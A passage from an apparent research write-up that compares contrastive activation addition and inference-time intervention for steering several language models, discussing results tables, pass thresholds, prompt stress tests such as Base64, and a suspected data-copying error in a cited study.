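| Qwen2.5 7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
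| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI) both raised the probability of the intended answer in all four models, but all eight combinations of method and model failed the first test. CAA passed the test of general ability in all four models and ITI in none. Only CAA in Gemma passed the stress tests.

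These verdicts depend heavily on the thresholds. On questions about hallucination, CAA raised Gemma's score from 0.66 to 0.80, just short of the required gain of 0.15. The score stayed at 0.73 or above with a role, a viewpoint or new labels. A model that starts above 0.85 cannot pass, because its score cannot rise by 0.15.

Most of the stress results depended on the Base64 test. All the Base64 scores are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so the models may have been unable to read the questions. On the role, viewpoint and label tests, seven of the eight combinations of method and model kept at least 80% of their steered score. The exception was ITI in Llama 2 7B. CAA in Gemma passed the Base64 test because its steered score was already low. It kept 83% of that score by falling from 0.58 to 0.48, whereas a fall from 0.77 to 0.51, also close to guessing, keeps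 66%.

The ratio also compares only steered scores. Adding a role or viewpoint to the prompt can change an unsteered model's answer too, so a lower score does not show that the vector stopped working. Comparing steered and unsteered models on each changed prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the vector.

Ding and colleagues report a larger drop for hallucination in Llama 2 7B, where role prompts lowered ITI's score from 0.83 to 0.68. But for the unsteered model and all four methods, the hallucination scores on ordinary prompts are identical to the corrigibility scores, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

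Ding and colleagues also examined Llama 2 13B's activations when ITI steered it on the refusal questions. With Base64, the activation changes were more alike in direction across questions than with ordinary text (their average cosine with the mean change was 0.91, against 0.60), although the answers were no better than guesses. A vector can therefore shift activations consistently without controlling what the model does.
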